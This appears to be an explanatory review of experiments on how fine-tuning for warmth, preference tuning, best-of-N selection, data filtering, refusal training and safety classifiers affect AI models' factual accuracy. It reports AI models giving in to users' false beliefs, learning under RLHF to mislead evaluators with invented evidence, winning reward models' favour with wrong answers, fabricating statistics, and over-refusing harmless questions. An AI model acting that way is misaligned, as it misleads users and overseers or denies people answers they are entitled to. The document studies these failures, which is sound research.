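In the most informative check, the researchers trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with cold replies, which were concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations does not always make these models less accurate. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any fact lost in the earlier rewriting that made the replies warm would probably be missing from both sets, so lost facts are unlikely to explain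 the difference between the warm and cold models. But the cold replies were also more direct, and directness may matter as much as warmth. The GPT-4o comparison is weaker because its cold training used a lower learning rate.

The last check replaced training with a system prompt that asked for warmth. In the preprint, Qwen's accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points on questions without a false belief and by 6 to 12 points on questions with one. Llama 70B's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions and did not fall in any of the nine conditions without a false belief. In the conditions with a false belief, its change ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 1.4. The final paper adds GPT-4o and describes the effect of prompting as smaller and less consistent than that of fine-tuning. A warm tone can therefore reduce accuracy without retraining, but it doesn't always do so.

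### Is warmth the cause, or the training data?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the conflict between warmth and accuracy may come from human language. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect relationships, so a model trained on their writing may associate kindness with avoiding contradiction. Human raters may strengthen this association if they reward warmth over correctness.

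None of the four checks included a model trained on the original, unchanged replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites. They also made a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, with answers from GPT-4o. In one version all the answers were warm, and in the other the tone depended on the subject, for instance direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA.

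| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared conversations, untouched | −4.3 | −5.7 | −9.0 |
| Shared conversations, warm | −6.0 | −6.3 | −5.3 |
| Test-like examples, warm | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Test-like examples, tone by subject | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.7 |

On average, training on the untouched replies reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell because the models were trained on long, casual conversations but tested on short factual questions. The results for the warm model trained on test-like examples support this conclusion. Its Llama version kept its accuracy on all three tests, and its replies scored higher than the original model's on all six of the team's main measures of empathy.

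This is the clearest case of warmth without a loss of factual accuracy, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the test-like set had no version with a neutral tone, so practice on similar questions could have raised accuracy by as much as warmth lowered it. The second is that the models scored lower on honesty under pressure, which Shi and colleagues measured with MASK, the benchmark from which Disinfo comes. MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked for its belief. After warm training on the test-like examples, the honesty score fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. When the tone depended on the subject, the scores were 42%, 51% and 62% respectively. The version with varied tones also scored higher than the uniformly warm one in all three models trained on the shared conversations. With only 125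 questions, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but they were in the same direction for every model.

Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models kept their accuracy after training on shared conversations, while Shi and colleagues' models lost accuracy after training on the untouched replies. Model size may explain part of the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the cold control only on models with 32 billion parameters or more, while Shi and colleagues tested the untouched replies only on small models, which fine-tuning damages more easily. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o rewrote the cold replies, which may have made them better training material than the old ChatGPT replies. Neither team trained a large model on the untouched replies, which would help settle the question.

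The largest average loss in accuracy was on MedQA, where a plain question contains no opinion to contradict. That loss should have been small if warmth reduced accuracy mainly by discouraging contradiction, so it fits a side effect of the training data better than it fits white lies. The extra errors on questions with false beliefs, and the fall in honesty under pressure, fit the explanation from human language. The training data probably caused much of the loss in plain factual accuracy, and uniform warmth probably caused some of the unwillingness to disagree.

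Better data can also remove other side effects of warmth. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote shared conversations so that the users were blunt and sceptical and the assistant's replies were warm but calming. Fine-tuning on ordinary warm rewrites made two of four small models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the new version made all four less likely to comply, and their replies still scored as warmer than the original models'. The effects of "warm data" can therefore differ greatly depending on the conversations in it. The study doesn't show that accuracy is preserved, because it measured safety, and scores on its only test of knowledge, MMLU, fell modestly in every model.

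### Asking current models for both

A developer can also ask a finished model to be accurate and kind. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested this in conversations of five user messages and five replies, in which a simulated user pressed the assistant for a false claim, undeserved praise or a biased recommendation. A judge model recorded whether the assistant gave in. In a separate set of scenarios, it recorded whether the assistant ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared about their feelings and circumstances. In the table, the first failure is labelled "sycophantic" and the second "cold".

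| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

The accuracy-first prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models tested but also made them all colder. The combined prompt, which Pulipaka and colleagues tried on four models, removed roughly half or more of the sycophancy without making the models colder. It still left 5 to 18 points more sycophancy than the accuracy-first prompt, so some conflict between warmth and avoiding sycophancy remained. They wrote the combined prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, which probably improved its results. Their measure of sycophancy also includes excessive praise and one-sided advice, so a lower score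 doesn't necessarily mean fewer factual errors.

The results suggest that current models can often be both kind and firm when told how, but training them to be so may be harder. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, one of preference tuning and one of supervised fine-tuning, in which models trained on carefully filtered data still turned out sycophantic.

### Training on approval

Preference tuning can reward agreement without anyone asking for it. It usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model π₀. The best possible model under that objective is

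π(y | x) = π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward for answer y to question x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user says that Leonard's studio opened in 1949, and the original model would answer 1948 with a probability of 60% and 1949 with a probability of 40%. If raters like agreement slightly better, so that the false answer earns 0.2 more, and β is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The tuned model says 1949 83% of the time. It has learned nothing about the studio, but it is now wrong more often and more confident. A reward model with the same bias would also favour the agreeable answer when ranking finished drafts.

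Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also makes wrong answers harder to detect. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained it with one of two reward models, based either on human judgments of such arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model earned a reward if its program passed a problem's two easiest tests.

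The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the outputs were correct. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced each output.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before | Wrong judgments, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
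|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on judgments of arguments, readers did worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own simple tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

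The time limits made deception easier. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so the readers had to rely heavily on the argument. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, based on a review of the code. They found that in the reading task the reward model was never given the passage, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The model in training was given a passage cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. It had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could earn a higher reward mainly by becoming more persuasive. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim.

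They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They object that the 2024 numbers show only what can happen when neither the model nor its grader has the facts. Developers should avoid that situation, but it can still arise when raters don't look things up.

Other experiments had mixed results. Shi and colleagues trained one small model with a reward for empathy. Its replies became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined, though this was a single run. The share of supported claims in biographies written by OLMo 3 rose after its developer's preference tuning. Training for approval therefore does not always reduce accuracy, and the effect depends on whether the people or models giving approval can recognise a false answer.

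OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning suggest that preference tuning can also affect calibration. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the entropy and log loss of other models before and after instruction tuning, a broader term for training a model to follow requests. Entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the text it generates, and log loss is the average of −log p over real text, where p is the probability that the model gave each next token. If two continuations are equally common in real text and the model gives each 50%, both measures equal 1 bit. If training moves the model to 90% and 10%, it becomes more certain but worse at predicting, so entropy falls to 0.47 bits and log loss rises to 1.74 bits.

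Instruction tuning changed both measures in these directions. The effect was larger in bigger models in some model families, but not all. The comparison concerns the wording of text in general, and a model can assign a higher probability to a particular phrasing without assigning a higher probability to a particular date. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the models' other training.

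## Experiments on choosing among candidate answers

A developer can also change a model's accuracy without further training by having it draft several answers and returning one of them. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how the developer selects the answer. If the developer uses a reward model to select it, any bias in the reward model's scores affects which answer the user sees.

### From eight drafts to one answer

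In the earlier example, five of the eight drafts about Herman Leonard's studio give 1948, two give 1949 and one is "I don't know". A reward model might score each 1948 draft 0.6, the two 1949 drafts 0.9 and 0.5, and the "I don't know" draft 0.2.

| Method | Steps | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Return the draft that the model itself considers most probable | Probably 1948 |
| Best-of-N | Score every draft and return the one with the top score | 1949 |
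| Majority vote | Group matching answers and return the largest group's answer | 1948, by five votes to two |
| Weighted vote | Group matching answers, add up the scores in each group and return the answer with the highest total | 1948, by 3.0 to 1.4 |
| Second model as judge | Show another model the question and the drafts, and return the one it ranks first | Depends on what the judge knows |
| Evidence check | Look up each answer in documents or a database and return the best supported one | 1948, if the source has the date |
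| Agreement test | Draw two answers, return the first if they match and otherwise abstain | 1948 in 39% of cases, 1949 in 6%, an abstention in 55% |

One overrated draft is enough to produce a wrong answer with best-of-N here, but it has little effect on either vote. Voting fails when the model often gives the same false answer, because that answer will win no matter how many drafts the developer generates. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, so it works better for dates and numbers than for biographies. Only the judge and the evidence check can add information that the first model lacks.

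### Best-of-N with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues, who proved that too many drafts can make best-of-N worse, also measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They generated about 20,000 drafts per problem and repeatedly drew random samples of N drafts. With OASST, a small reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew. At N = 8,192, all four models in the table were less accurate than with a single draft. The table shows relative changes, so a rise from 50% to 55% correct would appear as +10%.

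| Model writing the drafts | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

With the same number of drafts, Mistral's accuracy fell by an eighth using one reward model and rose by almost two thirds using another. The four reward models are in order of size, but size doesn't fully explain the results. On MATH, a set of harder problems, Llama-RM did better than the larger ArmoRM for all three models tested.

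With thousands of drafts, the result depends on the few that the reward model scores highest. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores for one GSM8K problem and found that the reward model ArmoRM gave its highest score to a right answer. On that problem, best-of-N will always succeed once N is large enough, even if ArmoRM misranks many lower-scoring drafts.

Their remedy, which samples from the drafts and uses the setting β to limit the influence of high scores, works in four steps:

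1. Draw N drafts and score them.
2. Find the cut-off c at which the weights w = max(0, (score − c)/β) average 1 across the drafts.
3. Go through drafts in random order, accept each with probability w/M (or 1, if w exceeds the fixed limit M), and return the first one accepted.
4. If no draft passes, return the one with the top score, as best-of-N would.

With OASST on GSM8K, the remedy turned the losses at N = 8,192 into gains of 5.2% for Llama and 4.2% for Mistral, while the two Phi models showed little net change. When the reward model is good, the remedy's caution can reduce the gains. With ArmoRM, Mistral gained 53% under the remedy and 64% under plain best-of-N.

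The comparison favours the remedy, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but left best-of-N at 8,192 drafts. They report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is also well chosen. In practice, then, the remedy reduces the loss from drawing far too many drafts, but the developer still needs some questions with known answers to choose β.

### Lowering the scores of unusual drafts

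Capping the influence of high scores treats all unusual drafts alike, including unusually good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead estimate for each draft how far to trust the reward model. They assume that its scores are reliable for ordinary drafts and unreliable for odd ones. To measure oddness, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary drafts. A large prediction error suggests that a draft is unlike those the network has seen. The method returns the draft with the highest value of

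r̂(x, y) − λ·‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where r̂ is the reward model's score, T is its internal representation of question x and draft y, P is the small network's prediction of T, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training P requires questions and drafts but no marked answers.

Yu and colleagues trained the small network on Llama 3.2 3B's draft answers to GSM8K problems. They then tested the method on GSM8K and two datasets not used to train the network: MATH-500, which contains harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. They used OASST as the reward model and values of N from 1 to 512.

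| Test and selection method | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K, penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K, both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500, reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500, penalty only | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500, both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, penalty only | 22.9% | 22.1% |
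| BIG-Bench Hard, both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score beat plain best-of-N by 3.3 points even when each method used its best N. On the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical draft worked better. OASST therefore made the results worse on those questions, and the penalty only partly made up for it.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt included an instruction to put the final number after a special marker, and ordinary drafts usually do so, so the penalty favours drafts that a grading program can read. An accuracy of 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is far worse than guessing, since many of the tasks are multiple choice. Best-of-N was therefore probably selecting many drafts with no readable answer as well as many with a wrong one.

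The small network also works less well if it predicts too accurately. A larger version halved the prediction error on ordinary drafts, but its best accuracy on GSM8K was about 80%, compared with 82% for the lighter versions. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger version also predicted odd drafts well, so it could no longer distinguish them from ordinary ones.

### What earns a high score

Yu and colleagues give two examples of drafts that the OASST reward model misranked. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question is how much more Raymond does than David, and the answer is 200 − 100 = 100 pounds. Out of 1,000 drafts, OASST gave the highest score to a long, numbered solution that halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and arrived at 50. On another problem, it ranked a short, correct solution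 976th. With the penalty, the wrong solution dropped to 996th and the correct one rose to first. These two chosen examples show that a reward model can score a wrong answer that looks careful above a correct one, but not how often this happens.

Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that preference models, which are reward models trained on people's comparisons of answers, sometimes scored a well-written answer that confirmed a user's false belief above a correct one. They studied reward models of that time, but any reward model trained on similar comparisons could pick up the same bias.

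A developer can make style less useful to a reward model by changing its training examples. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a reward model on experts' worked solutions. If all the good examples came from experts and all the bad ones from the language model, the reward model could separate them by style alone. The researchers therefore add the language model's own solutions to the good examples whenever the final answer matches the expert's. They also add expert solutions with inserted errors to the bad examples.

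A classifier estimates the probability D that each token belongs to a good solution. The token's reward is log D − log(1 − D), and a solution's score is based on the average reward of its tokens. When Fanconi and colleagues used these scores to choose among 16 drafts, accuracy rose by up to 17.4 percentage points. That was the largest gain in tests on school mathematics, medical reasoning and a broad set of examination questions, so a typical gain would be smaller. The labels for good solutions are imperfect, because a solution can reach the expert's answer through faulty reasoning.

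### No right draft, or a right draft missed

A low score after selection can mean that the model never wrote a correct draft or that the selection method failed to pick one. Researchers can distinguish these causes by measuring the share of questions for which at least one draft is correct. This share is called the oracle score because a perfect selector would reach it.

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) tested process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only the whole. They used seven sets of logic questions, with eight drafts per question from Qwen 2.5 7B. Each solution got the score of its lowest-scoring step. To train their own version, they generated 20,000 artificial chains of reasoning with a known first error, such as reading "A or B but not both" as "A or B or both". A program recalculated the later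 steps so that they followed from the error. The last two columns below are calculated from the oracle score of 80.0%.

| Selection method | Right answer returned | Right draft missed | No right draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 54.0% | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Process scores from Qwen without extra training | 56.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Process scores from a mathematics version of Qwen | 61.0% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
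| Process scores after training on known errors | 61.5% | 18.5% | 20.0% |

Even with the best method, almost half of the failures occurred on questions for which at least one draft was right. But the oracle score overstates the room for improvement, because a draft can reach the right answer by luck, without any sound reasoning for a selector to recognise. On a question with three possible answers, eight random guesses include the right one 96% of the time.

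Accuracy also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, majority vote was right on 80.2% of questions and Chi and Wang's trained model on 69.1%. On questions about keeping track of objects, majority vote was right on 31.3% and the trained model on 56.2%. A developer can't safely use results on one kind of question to choose a method for another.

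A more capable model can still miss the mistake when used as the judge. Chi and Wang gave several models 100 artificial solutions, each with seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1 correctly identified the first faulty step 82.5% of the time, GPT-5 57.5% and GPT-4o 16.0%.

### Choosing among factual answers

A selector can check the working in a draft answer to a mathematics problem, and for some problems a program can check the result itself. A date such as "1948" comes with no working, so the selector must judge it by using information it already has, looking up the date, or relying on how often the model repeats the answer.

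In *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026) tested using Wikidata, which stores facts as links between people, places and things, to rank candidate answers. Asked which Marvel Cinematic Universe film has Chadwick Boseman in the title role, one model put "Daredevil" first, although the right answer is "Black Panther". For each candidate, the researchers' program found the shortest chains of links between the candidate and the names in the question, and wrote them out as text. A small language model trained on right and wrong candidates then used this text to rank the candidates.

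The table shows how often the answer ranked first was right. The first three columns use Mintaka, a set of complex factual questions, with its yes/no and counting questions removed. The last uses MKQA, a set of real search queries.

| Method | Mintaka, T5-Large | Mintaka, Mistral 7B | Mintaka, Mixtral | MKQA, T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 24.0% | 46.6% | 51.7% | 43.1% |
| Majority vote | 22.1% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 43.1% |
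| Mistral as judge | 24.4% | 38.4% | 39.6% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | 41.4% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 25.6% |
| Linear regression on the shape of the graph | 23.4% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 32.4% |
| Trained ranker, question and answer only | 36.6% | 50.9% | 51.6% | 25.4% |
| Trained ranker with links | 39.0% | 49.6% | 50.7% | 36.4% |
| Trained ranker with links, candidate marked | 38.7% | 51.5% | 52.7% | |

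Only two of these methods beat the original order for all three models on Mintaka: Qwen as judge, and the trained ranker with links and a marker around the candidate. Both improved T5-Large's results greatly, but Mixtral's by a point or less. Several others made results worse, especially with the stronger models, because they replaced correct answers that the model had already ranked first.

The trained ranker achieved most of its gain from the question and answer alone, and links from the knowledge graph added at most 2.4 points on Mintaka. Qwen did about as well there without any links and slightly worse with them. For a weak model such as T5-Large, consulting a better-informed model may be more useful than looking up connections in the graph.

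On MKQA, no method improved on T5-XL's original order. Mintaka labels the people and things that each question mentions, but MKQA does not, so the program first had to identify them and could follow links from the wrong one. The scores are consistent with a test of only 281 questions, which makes small differences meaningless, but the drop from 43.1% to 25.6% with Qwen as judge is too large to be explained by the size of the test. Links raised the trained ranker's score by 11 points, but it still scored below the original order.

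This study did not test majority vote fairly, because its candidates came from a search designed to avoid repetition. An answer's frequency among them is therefore a weaker sign of the model's confidence than it would be among independent drafts.

The results also give a minimum for the oracle score. With the best rankings, the right answer was among the first three candidates for about 63% of Mintaka questions, for both T5-Large and Mixtral. T5-Large had therefore produced the right answer for at least that share of questions, but ranked it first for only 24%. Using Qwen's judgments raised the latter figure by 17 points, out of a possible gain of at least 39. For Mixtral, the possible gain was at least 11 points, and the best method improved the score by one point.

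A lookup can introduce new errors. Salnikov and colleagues tried two neural networks that turned the links into fluent sentences. One produced the claim that Leonardo DiCaprio "played the role of Jack Sparrow in the film Titanic", and the other that Louisa May Alcott and the fictional girl Ramona Quimby are both men. A plain list of the links generally gave slightly better rankings than either network's sentences.

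### Abstaining when two answers differ

When every candidate is doubtful, it may be better to return no answer. On SimpleQA, the agreement test reduced the number of both correct and false answers from the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested, but it raised the models' scores whenever the prompt stated a penalty for errors.

A short calculation helps explain why. Suppose the model always answers, each answer to a particular question is right with probability p, and two independent answers are the same wrong one with probability s. With a penalty of L points for an error, a single answer has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, while the agreement test has an expected score of p² − sL. Since s can't exceed (1 − p)², the test's advantage is at least

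p(1 − p)(L − 1).

With a penalty of 1 or more, the test therefore never lowers the expected score on a question the model would otherwise always answer. It does lower accuracy, by p(1 − p). The drop is 25 percentage points for a question the model gets right half the time, and almost nothing for one it nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

The test helps more when the model's errors vary. For a question with p = 0.5 and a penalty of 3, a single answer scores −1 on average. If the wrong answers never match, the test returns the right answer a quarter of the time and abstains otherwise, for an average score of +0.25. If the model always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the test returns right and wrong answers equally often and scores −0.50 on average. The test improves the score in both cases, but the answers it returns in the second case are no more reliable than a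 single answer.

A model that always gives the wrong date of 1949 for Leonard's studio will pass the test every time. The error can be revealed only by a judge with the correct date or a source that contains it, not by asking the model again or taking a majority vote over a thousand drafts.

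## Experiments on filtering training data, requests and answers

A filter can leave a user without an answer even when every draft is correct. Most filters target dangerous material rather than false material, so how much they reduce accuracy depends on how much harmless material they also remove.

### Deleting a subject from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about a dangerous subject from a model's training data leaves it with little knowledge of that subject. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To find text about hazardous biology, they flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training text and 9.4% in a shorter final stage of higher-quality text. The strong filter deleted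 all flagged documents. The mild filter passed them to a small classifier, which approved almost half of those in the final stage.

Every version of the model trained on the same amount of text, so the differences between them come from what the text contained. The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but itself harmless. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test, in which the model rated each option without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

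| Filter (main training, final stage) | Hazardous biology, options together | Hazardous biology, options apart | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong, strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strong, mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Mild, mild | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filters removed between 42% and 50% of the model's lead over guessing when the options were presented together, and at least 84% when they were presented separately. Extra training on almost 100,000 multiple-choice questions improved both the filtered and unfiltered models by about 2 points, but the gap of about 10 points between them remained, so the filtered model was not simply less used to such questions.

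Filtering hardly changed the models' general knowledge. Strong filtering throughout lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, while combining the strong and mild filters lowered it by 0.1. Some filtered models have higher averages, but this is probably noise. The gains come mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, on which the unfiltered model scored 47.1% in this comparison but 51.9% in another part of the paper. Without LAMBADA, the averages in the first three rows are 59.0%, 58.3% and 59.2%.

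The strong filter deleted a lot of harmless text. Its word list included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". When the team instead removed only documents that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous, they lost 0.94% of the main training text, about a ninth of what the word list removed. By that standard, roughly eight in nine of the documents deleted by the word list were harmless, as one would expect when hazardous documents are rare. A loss of accuracy in ordinary biology would barely change the averages above, because only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are close to it.

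In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and replaced them with other text. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss in school and college chemistry and biology, the rest of MMLU, mathematics, or predicting code and prose. When they filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

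Chen and colleagues describe the result as a 33% reduction because the gap between the model's accuracy and chance shrank by a third, which amounts to three more wrong answers per hundred questions. The unfiltered model scored so little above chance on the subject that the experiment can't show how well the same filter would work on a much stronger model.

They also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to its effect on training. A filter based on prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at sorting artificial documents. But when they added it as a second step, the trained model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

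O'Brien and colleagues discuss work by Maini and colleagues and by a team led by Li, both from 2025, who removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents. They suggest it may not work for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge and which a model may have to recognise to avoid. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment in their paper compares the two kinds of content under the same conditions.

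O'Brien and colleagues had a model write false versions of hazardous papers and added them to the training text. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on WMDP. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models guess the answers.

A model trained on filtered data can still use information from a document in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A search tool can therefore restore a deleted fact both for a student who needs it and for someone with bad intentions.

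Outsiders know little about how commercial developers filter training text. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, calls the large companies "incredibly secretive" about such work. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which might preserve more harmless text. But Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

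### Training a model to refuse

Developers can train a model not to discuss a subject it has learned. The risk is over-refusal, where the model also refuses harmless requests, though current models rarely do this on their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, reports results on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Both sets cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The columns marked "API" show results without a system prompt, and those marked "app" show results with the claude.ai system prompt.

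| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, app | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.91% |

For all three models, the app was safer but refused more harmless requests. With Fable 5, it safely handled 1.57 more of every hundred harmful requests and refused 0.48 more of every hundred harmless ones. If one sensitive request in a hundred were harmful, the app would mistakenly refuse about 30 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it handled safely. It still refused fewer than one in a hundred harmless requests.

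These totals may hide large differences between subjects. Anthropic reports that, in tests on security-related programming, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The system card gives no separate rates for medicine, law or history, where harmless questions often mention poisons, crimes or massacres.

In 2025, OpenAI moved from flat refusals towards safe completions, which leave out only the dangerous part of an answer. Someone who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous might then learn the maximum daily dose and the signs of an overdose. This should recover some correct answers, but it also makes over-refusal harder to count, because a test that records only whether the model engaged with the request will not detect when a reply omits the fact the user needed.

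Training for truthfulness can in turn affect refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues found that changing a model's internal activity to make its answers more truthful also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. They traced this to components inside the model that contribute to both false answers and refusals. Larger gains in accuracy came with disproportionately larger increases in compliance. When accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 15.6%, compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 2.2%. When accuracy reached 26.1%, compliance reached 74.8%.

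Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a form of fine-tuning that protects the features linked to refusal. They report that it preserved both safety and performance on other tasks, so the trade-off may be avoidable. The evidence comes mainly from one model with 8 billion parameters and a single test of truthfulness, so it doesn't show that larger commercial models face the same trade-off.

A model can also answer more questions without becoming more accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate the more truthful behaviour with a reply to a question about crime rates by race, which the original model refused to answer. The reply attributes six rates to the FBI, all ending in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model probably made them up. A refusal would have been less informative, but it would not have given the user doubtful statistics.

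### Classifiers and weaker substitute models

A classifier can stop a request even if the model would have answered it. When one of Claude Fable 5's classifiers detects a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or certain kinds of AI development, the Claude apps fall back to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. API customers get a refusal unless they have turned this fallback on.

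At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had set them cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and it expected them to catch some harmless requests.

The average says little about a biology student's experience. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned and undated test of an early version, put 120 questions from MMLU to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports these results for Fable 5:

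| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

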